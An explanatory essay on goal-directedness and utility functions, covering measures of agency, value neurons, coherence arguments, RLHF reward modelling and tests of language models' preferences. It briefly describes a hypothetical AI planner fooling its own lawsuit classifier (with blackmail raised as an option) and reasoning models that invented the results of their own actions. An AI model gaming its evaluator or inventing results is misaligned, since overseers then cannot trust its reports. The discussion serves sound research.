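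MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure based on prediction. They exclude trivial utility functions by restricting what the function may depend on, though they mention that one could penalise complicated functions instead. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how strongly this behaviour suggests that the mouse is after the cheese, they assign a utility of 1 to cheese and −1 to no cheese.

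They then need to know how a cheese-seeker would behave. A perfect one would always reach the cheese, but a clumsy mouse can want cheese too. So for each rate of success, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which adds as few assumptions as possible. It follows the formula

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it almost always goes the right way. The best prediction for this mouse comes from β = ln 2, which gives 2 / (2 + 1/2) = 0.8.

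Finally, they score the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to what the mouse did, and subtract the score of a coin toss:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident. Doubling both utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β is then half as large.

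When an agent's goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search through many utility functions and keep the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. They tested this on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff, and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for the true goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But the search still found high scores, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true one did.

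Shah's problem returns if the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions, because any agent that doesn't act at random then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be uninformative. The score also covers only situations in which someone observed the agent, so it may not distinguish the delivery robot that seeks customers from the one that seeks green doors.

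Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that goes to the cheese in a maze may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may or may not still come if it could only eat the cheese later. Each extra condition makes a slightly different goal, and the mouse's past behavior may fit them all. Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse that competes for the cheese. If one mouse walks away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and predictions that account for this quickly take too much computation. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system. This is probably right, but it only partly undermines such scores. Two researchers who agree on what the goal might depend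 on will get the same score for the same mouse, and they can test some rival goals by changing what is in the maze.

The mouse's score also confuses wanting cheese with being able to find it, since a mouse with a blocked nose would score badly however hungry it was. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with the formula

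goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. They also test how well the model estimates a block's height when that is its only task, then simulate the towers it would build if it measured equally well while building. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers 18 cm and the model's actual towers 17 cm, the model's score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

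In tests of eight models in March and April 2025, most did not fully use their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. These models are now old, and the tests left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions. The measure also takes the goal from the instructions, so a low score shows that a model didn't do all it could for that goal, but not whether it was pursuing another one.

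### Looking for the mechanism

One could instead require the agent to contain something that acts as a utility function. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay by Belrose and Pope on the blog AI Optimists, argues against a common version of this idea, in which an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. If somebody replaced "deliver parcels" with "take over the world", the engine would pursue the new goal as competently as the old one. Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are basic to explaining an AI's behaviour. They think that an AI instead learns many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, and that people may then describe some patterns in its behaviour as goals.

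They argue, in part, that a goal slot is wasteful because an engine that could serve any goal would have to store information that is useless for its actual goal. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable parts.

They also argue that a score inside a system needn't be what the system as a whole pursues. They imagine a hospital's planning system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, has a classifier estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Belrose and Pope expect that if the system could consider enough plans, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate. It wouldn't go to any length to prevent lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers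 into cancelling all surgery, because nothing in the classifier's training would make blackmail look especially safe. The example shows that finding an internal score doesn't tell us what the system will do, even though the system still chooses whatever scores best.

Their last example is a frog. Most small black dots in a frog's surroundings are flies, so natural selection has no way to favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at black dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he was wrong to assume that the frog has one precise goal, because evolution only has to produce frogs that do the right thing in the situations they are likely to meet. But the difference could matter in other situations, such as when somebody rolls lead pellets past the frog.

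They add that an agent's goals can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation, so behaviour must be more basic. Meacham and Weisberg describe a Sherlock Holmes who, after a blow to the head, wants to harm Irene Adler but always chooses what keeps her safe. If this story makes sense, it is a counterexample. Belrose and Pope answer that a change of goals with no effect on behaviour would have no practical consequences.

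A more moderate reply is that Belrose and Pope are mostly right about language models but wrong about humans. Evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet they have separate hearts and livers, so training a network as a whole doesn't show that it will have no separate parts. Explaining goals in simpler terms also doesn't require explaining them by behaviour, since one could appeal to mechanisms in the brain instead. People do seem to have something like a goal slot, because the same person can use her memory, calendar and knowledge of the city to plan either a wedding or a burglary.

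Language models can also take a goal from their instructions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of a model while it pursued such a goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, move through mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change how well the model did. But when the maze contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from games that keys are worth having.

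Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network, called a probe, to read the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two steps of its true position. On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the map. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal but mistaken about where things were. Some of these matches may be luck, because moving the goal on a map makes some wrong moves right.

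Arghal and colleagues had less success in changing the model's behaviour by editing its internal activity. Editing one layer at the positions where the probe had read the map had no effect. To alter the model's moves, they had to edit every layer at once, at certain other positions. On the internal reading, an agent has a utility function only if a quantity inside it causes its choices. Arghal and colleagues found a map and some traces of a plan, but neither is a utility, and they have not shown that either causes the moves.

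### Juice and neurons

The best evidence for utilities inside an agent comes from animals. Suppose a monkey chooses between different amounts of two juices, and takes one drop of grape juice about as often as three drops of apple juice. A drop of grape is then worth three drops of apple to that monkey. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that the activity of some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, tracked values of this kind.

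*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* describes three groups of such neurons. Some fire according to the value of one offer, some according to which juice the monkey chooses, and some according to the value of the chosen offer. Together they represent the decision's inputs and outputs. In the same study, weak electrical stimulation of the region disrupted the comparison of the two values without altering the values. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, showed monkeys two options one after the other and found many neurons that encoded the difference in value when the second option appeared.

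Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues found similar groups of neurons in mice (*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, 2020). When they switched the region off, the mice chose less consistently, and the rate at which they traded one juice for another changed erratically. In monkeys, the neurons seem to combine different considerations into one value. According to *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices*, orbitofrontal neurons encode the value of an offer after accounting for the effort required to get it, whereas neurons in the neighbouring dorsal anterior cingulate cortex don't appear to encode the value of offers at all.

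However, these neurons do not have a fixed scale. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* explains that their firing rises linearly with the value of the offer, and more steeply when the range of offers is narrower. Suppose a neuron for apple juice and a neuron for grape juice each fire between 0 and 20 times a second, and the best offer of each juice is worth 10 to the monkey. If an experimenter halves the largest apple offer, an apple offer worth 5 will produce 20 spikes a second instead of 10, as many as a grape offer worth 10. If the brain only compared the two rates, the monkey would then overvalue apple juice. In the experiments, changing the range didn't affect the animals' preferences, so something later in the decision must correct for the change in firing.

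The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not represent economic value at all. In their alternative account, animals learn directly which action to take, without first giving each option a number. Evidence that neurons represent value is hard to interpret because experimenters infer the values from the animal's choices and then look for neurons whose activity tracks them. Those neurons could encode something correlated with value, such as how strongly the animal is inclined to choose an option. Stimulating the brain region or switching it off gives better evidence because it shows that the region affects choice. But the region might affect choice without representing value, since animals might also choose erratically if they could no longer remember which option was which.

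If the neurons do encode value, then a monkey has something like a utility function for juice. It doesn't follow that the monkey values juice, safety and company on a single scale, let alone that it ranks complete states of the world.

### Treating something as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this way of treating a system the intentional stance. This gives an answer to Shah that doesn't depend on the agent's internal structure. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that every object maximises some utility function, but argues that if modelling something as a utility maximiser is a good idea for you, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. You couldn't use Shah's function to predict the twitching robot, because you would have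 to know how it was going to twitch before you could write the function down.

Whether the stance is useful depends partly on the observer. A visitor may find it easiest to think that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, while an engineer with the wiring diagram doesn't need to. Levine suggests a test that depends less on the observer. If someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder. It pursued a temperature only as long as nobody changed its surroundings. To keep succeeding after such changes, an agent would have to keep track of what causes what.

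Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes this precise. If researchers know an agent's utility function, and the agent chooses well under a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings, they can work out its beliefs about cause and effect. Suppose a medical AI wants only to cure patients. Treatment A works only on bacterial infections, while treatment B works equally well on bacterial and viral ones. The researchers vary the chance that the infection is bacterial and find that the AI switches from B to A when that chance reaches 50%. The AI must then believe that A cures bacterial infections twice as often as B does. The theorem doesn't show how the AI stores this belief, or whether anything inside it corresponds to the belief.

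In a related dispute in economics, behaviourists think preferences are nothing more than choices, and mentalists disagree. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend mentalism, comparing preferences to electrons, which nobody can see but which physicists accept as real because they explain what we can observe. On their view, preferences can be real without economists having to replace them with descriptions of brain processes.

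Grace has an example that favours the mentalists. Two couples are in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit and talk. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we should expect the second couple to settle their argument and drive off. A behaviourist can correctly reply that offering both couples enough choices would reveal the difference, but an observer who has seen only the parked cars still has to guess what is going on inside them.

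### Grace's reply to Shah

Grace accepts that any behaviour maximises some utility function. But she thinks Shah's argument shows only that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, and that for AI it matters which behaviours coherence makes likely. An agent can also look coherent to an observer while acting against its own preferences. If the twitching robot has preferences and twitching doesn't satisfy them, it has a reason to change, even though Shah's function fits its behaviour perfectly.

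Her more realistic example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week, still without morning classes. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, or it may just like agreeing to things. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and to save money, and weighs these aims differently each time it compares two offers, then it is wasting money by its own preferences. That gives it a reason to make its weights consistent. If it doesn't, its makers may do so, or a more consistent rival may replace it.

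Grace expects such corrections to be small. If an agent is indifferent to trading a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on an exchange rate of twelve than to develop an unrelated goal or a desire for one particular sequence of red and blue balls. After the correction, it wants much the same things as before but wastes less effort. Similarly, a company that keeps changing chief executives, each with different plans, will achieve less than one that sticks to a plan. So she thinks pressure towards coherence is usually also pressure towards pursuing goals more effectively, and at least weakly towards danger.

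This seems a good reply to anyone who takes Shah to have shown that coherence has no bearing on behaviour. But it assumes an agent that already cares about ordinary outcomes such as money and gym memberships, and a defender of Shah can say that this is much of what the coherence argument was supposed to establish. Developers may well build such agents, particularly if they train them by scoring results, but that is a prediction about developers and their methods.

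Grace doesn't think it's obvious that coherence arguments apply to a creature that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. She also doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. Some odd preferences give an agent no internal pressure to change. For example, an agent that consistently values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days has nothing to correct. Its owner might still correct it if it trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on a Tuesday and she never wants to give more than thirteen.

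### Agents as predictors

Active inference, a rival model from theoretical neuroscience, describes an agent without starting from a utility function. As Levine sets it out, an agent is a predictor that acts to make its predictions come true. Its goal is a probability distribution g over the observations it would like to receive. Its surprise at an observation is −ln g, so observations with a low probability under g are very surprising.

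Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C. To add some numbers, suppose that g gives 37°C a probability of 0.9 and 35°C a probability of 0.1. The surprises are then about 0.11 and 2.30. If the creature goes out without a coat, it has an even chance of ending up at either temperature, and with a coat it has a 95% chance of staying at 37°C. Its expected surprise is

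without a coat: 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 2.30 ≈ 1.20

with a coat: 0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 2.30 ≈ 0.22

So the agent puts on the coat. A utility maximiser with u = ln g, which gives 37°C a utility of −0.11 and 35°C a utility of −2.30, would do the same. Conversely, adding a suitable constant to any bounded utility function on observations turns it into the logarithm of a goal distribution. This part of the model therefore doesn't answer Shah's argument, because an observer who may choose any goal distribution can make an agent's behaviour look like successful prediction as easily as maximisation.

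The translation covers only utilities that depend on observations and add up over time. A mother may want her son to be safe, and not just to receive reassuring letters. No distribution over her own observations can express that preference. But the predictor has more realistic beliefs. An ideal utility maximiser updates its beliefs exactly by the laws of probability, which takes far too much computation in a complicated world. The predictor picks the best approximation from a limited set of beliefs it can handle.

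Active inference also gives the agent credit for whatever it expects to learn from its next observation. This is part of the standard answer to the old objection that a creature wanting only to avoid surprise would sit in a dark, quiet room. The rest is that the creature measures surprise against its goals instead of its expectations, so a hungry creature would find the dark room very surprising.

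The credit for learning could make the two models predict different choices. A utility maximiser that cares only about its own temperature will make an effort to learn how cold it is outside if this helps it decide whether to wear a coat, but not if it has already decided to stay in. The predictor might make the effort in both cases. A theorist could still keep the utility function by adding curiosity to the things it rewards.

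## How human choices are fitted with a utility function when AI is trained

Developers routinely fit utility functions to people's choices when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare pairs of answers from a model. Engineers fit scores to these comparisons and then train the model to give answers that score highly. The fitted scores are the reward function, and they are also a utility function for the raters in the as-if sense, since they summarise what the raters chose.

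Comparisons are useful when nobody can write down what makes an answer good. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. No formula picks out the better poem, but a reader can say which one she likes. Alongside RLHF, developers now give models examples to imitate, and in fields like mathematics, where a program can check the answer, they can reward correct answers directly. According to Lambert, RLHF mainly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

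### From comparisons to scores

Raters disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, so scores can't fit all their choices exactly. A random utility model treats the inconsistency as noise. Each option has a fixed score, but whenever someone compares two options, she adds a random amount to each score and picks the option with the higher total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed in 1927 that the noise follows a bell curve. If the noise on each option has a standard deviation of 1, then

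P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √2)

where r_A and r_B are the scores and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Most reward models instead use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which corresponds to noise of a slightly different shape:

P(A over B) = e^r_A / (e^r_A + e^r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1 more than B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), so people should choose A about 73% of the time. Thurstone's formula gives 76%. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, because only differences matter. The unit is fixed by the 73% choice rate, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's unit was arbitrary. The scores therefore measure how reliably people choose one answer over another, which may not be how much they care.

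The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and an answer into a single number. For each comparison, engineers compute a loss, which is large if the model gave a low probability to what the rater chose:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Suppose 73 raters out of 100 choose answer A over answer B. If the model gives both answers the same score, the average loss is 0.69. Scoring A higher by 1 lowers the loss to 0.58, but scoring it higher by 3 raises the loss to 0.86, because the model then gives much too low a probability to B, which 27 raters chose. Training therefore settles on a difference of about 1. The model also learns to score answers that nobody has rated, which is why engineers want a model instead of a table of votes.

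When raters are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart. Everybody who likes money prefers eleven dollars to ten, and a thousand to ten. Neither comparison by itself determines how large the gap in scores should be, and in theory both gaps grow forever unless engineers penalise extreme scores. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early experiment in which people compared short video clips, also assumes that raters make mistakes at a constant rate. Without that assumption, one mistake in an obvious case could pull the scores much too close together.

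Their raters could also mark two clips as equally good or as incomparable. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip but left incomparable pairs out of the data, which amounts to discarding the raters' preferential gaps. If raters have to choose instead, the model treats their gaps as indifference and fits them badly. Suppose the woman choosing between the egg and the album picks each half the time, still does so after someone adds a dollar to the egg, and always picks the egg with the dollar over the egg alone. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting scores are about 0.76 for the egg with the dollar, 0 for the album and −0.76 for the egg. With these scores, the model predicts that she will take the egg with the dollar over the album 68% of the time and over the plain egg 82% of the time. The true rates are 50% and 100%.

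Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Lambert describes an early project with an eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but its engineers still reduced each rating to a choice between A and B before training.

### From scores to a trained model

Engineers then train the language model to get high scores without drifting far from how it behaved before. They limit the drift because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those the raters saw. A number β sets how strong the limit is. The ideal result of this training is

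new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

If a model gives answers A and B equally often before training, and A scores 1 more, then training with β = 1 makes it give A 73% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, the scores influence the model more strongly, and the odds in favour of A are e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. The model then almost never gives the answer that 27 of the 100 raters preferred, even if the reward model accurately describes how the population is divided.

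Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model by running this formula backwards:

score = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant disappears when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The difference in scores can therefore be calculated from β and how much training has changed the language model's probability of giving each answer. For example, if training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, and β = 0.5, the difference is 0.5 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5) ≈ 0.69. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 67% of raters should then prefer the first answer. Engineers adjust the language model until such predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

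Direct preference optimization removes a stage of training, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with making training simpler and more stable. But it uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as ordinary RLHF and is designed to reach the same result, so it also assumes that one set of scores underlies everyone's choices. The implied scores don't show that the trained model has a utility function of its own. Researchers have to test that separately by studying the model's choices.

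### What happens when raters disagree

The reward model normally sees the prompt and the answers but not who compared them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input. Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while 40% value B at 1 and A at 0. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and its fitted score is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. The average utilities favour B:

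A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60

B: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94

If the 60% had cared enormously about getting A, the votes would have been the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, because such choices don't show how strongly people prefer an option, no method that uses only them can always rank the options correctly by average utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't put two people's utilities on a common scale, so one could object that these averages are meaningless. Still, in some cases it is hard to deny that one group has more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for poorer students. RLHF would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less often. The majority would have a little less to read, but some poorer students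 might not find out how they could afford college.

Inconsistent choices can supply some of the missing information. Suppose that each rater in the example above chooses noisily, following the Bradley–Terry formula with her own utilities. The 60% who prefer A barely care, so they pick it only 52% of the time. The other 40% pick it 27% of the time, so A wins only 42% of the comparisons overall. The fitted scores now favour B, as the average utilities do. In a related result, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches average utility if the differences between raters act like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because the raters disagree about one kind of answer in particular.

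With three or more answers, the fitted scores can contradict the preference of a majority of raters. Suppose 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Raters who prefer it to each rival | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

The averages in the last column are a form of the Borda count, a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores always rank the answers in the same order as these averages, provided that raters compare every pair equally often and the model is free to give each answer any score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. In this example B gets the highest score, and the model predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, although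 60% chose A. Without C, which every rater likes less than B, A would have had the highest score.

This outcome may be reasonable, since 40% of raters put A last. But it gives the majority a reason to lie. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF shares this weakness with the Borda count.

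Pooled choices can also be cyclic when no individual's are. If a third of the raters rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each rater has a utility function, but the majority's preferences are cyclic, like those of the traveller who paid to keep swapping tickets. Every answer has a Borda average of 50%, so the fitted scores are equal and the model predicts an even split on every pair, as it would if every rater were indifferent.

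Rafailov and colleagues mention an approach that needs no scores, taken from another line of research. It looks for a *von Neumann winner*, a way of answering that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other. In the circular case, this means giving each answer a third of the time, and in the table's example it means giving A. This avoids inventing a ranking that the raters don't share, though it still lets a narrow majority win every time.

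Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal, distributional preference learning, keeps the scores but records how much they vary. In one version, each answer gets an average score μ and a spread s, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

This is Thurstone's formula, except that training also estimates the amount of noise for each answer. Engineers can take a large amount of noise as a sign that raters judged the answer by different standards.

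Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. The figure fell to 13% when they used a version that estimates a range of scores for each answer, and judged the answer by nearly the worst score in that range. Accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only slightly, from 68% to 66%. These results are for reward models from 2023, not for chatbots trained with them.

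A spread shows that people disagree without identifying who agrees with whom. In the circular case, each answer would get the same average and the same spread, so the three groups' rankings would still be lost. To keep the rankings separate, developers would have to record who made each choice, or at least infer which choices came from similar people. Lambert mentions ongoing research on datasets that represent different populations and on models adapted to individual users.

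### Wanting something and planning badly

A random utility model assumes that people's mistakes are random, but many are systematic. A father who loses to his daughter at chess every evening may be trying to win and playing badly, or he may be losing on purpose so that she enjoys the game. An observer who sees only his moves can't tell which, because inferring what he wants requires knowing how well he plays, and vice versa.

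Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. So even if an observer could predict the father's every move, in every possible position, his behaviour would be compatible with his wanting anything at all. Among the accounts that fit are these:

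- He wants nothing, and his planner produces these moves whatever he wants.
- He wants to make exactly the moves he makes, and he is perfect at getting what he wants.
- He wants to avoid exactly the moves he makes, and he is perfectly bad at it.

The account that makes him perfect uses the same trick as Shah's utility function for the twitching robot. Whatever the true account is, a reversed version also fits his choices equally well. If he wants to win but overlooks his daughter's knights, one can equally suppose that he wants to lose, and that his planner reverses his goal before applying the same skills and blind spot.

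When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward turns any such program into one that produces the father's behaviour, so the original program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of his behaviour. The three accounts in the list come close to this limit, because each consists of the behaviour plus a line or two of code. The mirror image adds only two minus signs to the true account, so it is about as simple.

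The true account is probably longer than the absurd ones. It has to include the size of each bias, such as the tendency to offer more for a product after seeing an irrelevant high number, which seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked subjects in 1974 about Allais's lotteries, the subjects disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true account is more complicated than the absurd ones, and their whole argument depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true account is the shortest program, but one would need to know the true account first.

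This is a worse problem than the delivery drone's faulty map, because watching for longer can't solve it. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has already seen everything the father would do. An AI that picked the mirror image would work against him whenever it acted on his behalf, and nothing in his behaviour would be evidence that it was wrong.

Yet people infer what others want all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these don't come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few would let an AI work out the rest from data. For instance, nearly everyone would assume that a person who cries out and pulls her hand off a stove did not want to be burned.

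The Bradley–Terry formula is an assumption of this kind. It assumes that people choose the option they prefer more often than not, which rules out the mirror image. But the formula can't represent an error that most raters share. Lambert notes that raters tend to favour longer answers and answers that flatter them or agree with them. The reward model then treats length and flattery as things people want. Some people may want flattery, but a developer who thinks favouring it is a mistake must base that judgement on something other than the data. Developers can add biases to the model of human choice, but only those that psychologists have already found. If the model learns the biases itself, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns, unless something limits which biases it may consider.

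### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a better account of people's mistakes wouldn't be enough, because preferences are the wrong target. They criticise four ideas they call preferentist: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

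Part of their complaint is that people construct preferences from reasons and values. Somebody may reject an answer because it is cruel or because it is false, but the reward model receives the same vote either way. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) draws on philosophers' distinction between thin concepts like "bad" and thick ones like "cruel", which also describe what is bad about something. A system that knew why people rejected an answer might cope better with a new situation in which an answer was cruel but true, or false but not cruel.

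A person's preferences also change over time and with the setting, and some of them don't form a complete ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that models could keep several scores for each option instead of one. If the egg's owner has separate scores for money and for memories, the egg with a dollar beats the egg alone because it scores higher on money and no lower on memories. Neither beats the album, which scores lower on money but higher on memories. This fits her choices, but a system with several scores also needs a rule for how to act when they conflict.

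Their larger proposal is to align each AI system with norms suited to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would. An AI that prepares tax returns would refuse to hide a client's income, as a good accountant would, even if the client strongly preferred it. Li applies the idea to hospitals. Nurses may learn to focus on caring for the whole patient and speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus more on diagnosis and treatment, though both follow principles such as respect for patients' autonomy. A reward model trained on their pooled ratings could lose these differences.

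Li warns that negotiation burdens the groups concerned with stating their values, and that communities less able to organise may end up worse served. Negotiation also leaves open whose agreement should count, which is partly a moral question. And an agreed norm such as "be honest but tactful" doesn't settle which of two answers a chatbot should give. To apply the norm, developers would probably show people pairs of answers and ask which one follows it better. They could then fit a reward model to the replies.

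Norms and preference models are therefore more compatible than they look. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that developers often confuse judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. RLHF can avoid this by asking raters narrower questions and keeping the answers separate. The dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues used originally had separate questions about helpfulness and harm. The problem arose from training one reward model on both sets of answers without including in its input which question each rater had answered.

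The best argument for keeping preference models is that judging is easier than writing. Most people couldn't write a good poem or a good explanation of a tax rule, let alone define one, but they can often pick the better of two. Lambert agrees with the critics that no single reward function could capture human values, but he calls the Bradley–Terry formula a useful approximation and thinks people's comparisons contain so much information that developers would struggle to replace them. A reward model doesn't have to be a true theory of what people want if engineers keep the language model close to its earlier behaviour and check whether its answers have improved.

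That defence works best when a rater can see everything that matters in the two answers and a mistake does little harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, but they object to using it for assistants with a much broader scope. A rater who compares two treatment plans for a patient may not know how either would turn out, and she may choose only on the basis of which sounds better.

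## Whether current language models have utility functions

Researchers test whether a language model's choices fit a utility function by having the model choose between pairs of options and fitting scores to those choices.

### Five hundred outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models in this way. The options were 500 one-sentence outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers showed the model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to choose the pairs whose answers were likely to be most informative. They asked each question repeatedly, swapping the order of the options, and counted how often each outcome won. If a model always answered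 "A", each outcome would therefore win half the time, as if the model were indifferent.

They then fitted Thurstone's model to the win rates, giving each outcome an average score and a spread. The larger the language model, the more accurately these scores predicted choices they had left out of the fitting. Larger models were also less likely to have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of trios of outcomes would be cyclic, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

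Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models also have more complete preferences, but they measured how confidently a model chose. When a model has to answer "A" or "B", its answer can't show a preferential gap. Detecting one would require slightly improving one of the options, as with the egg and the album.

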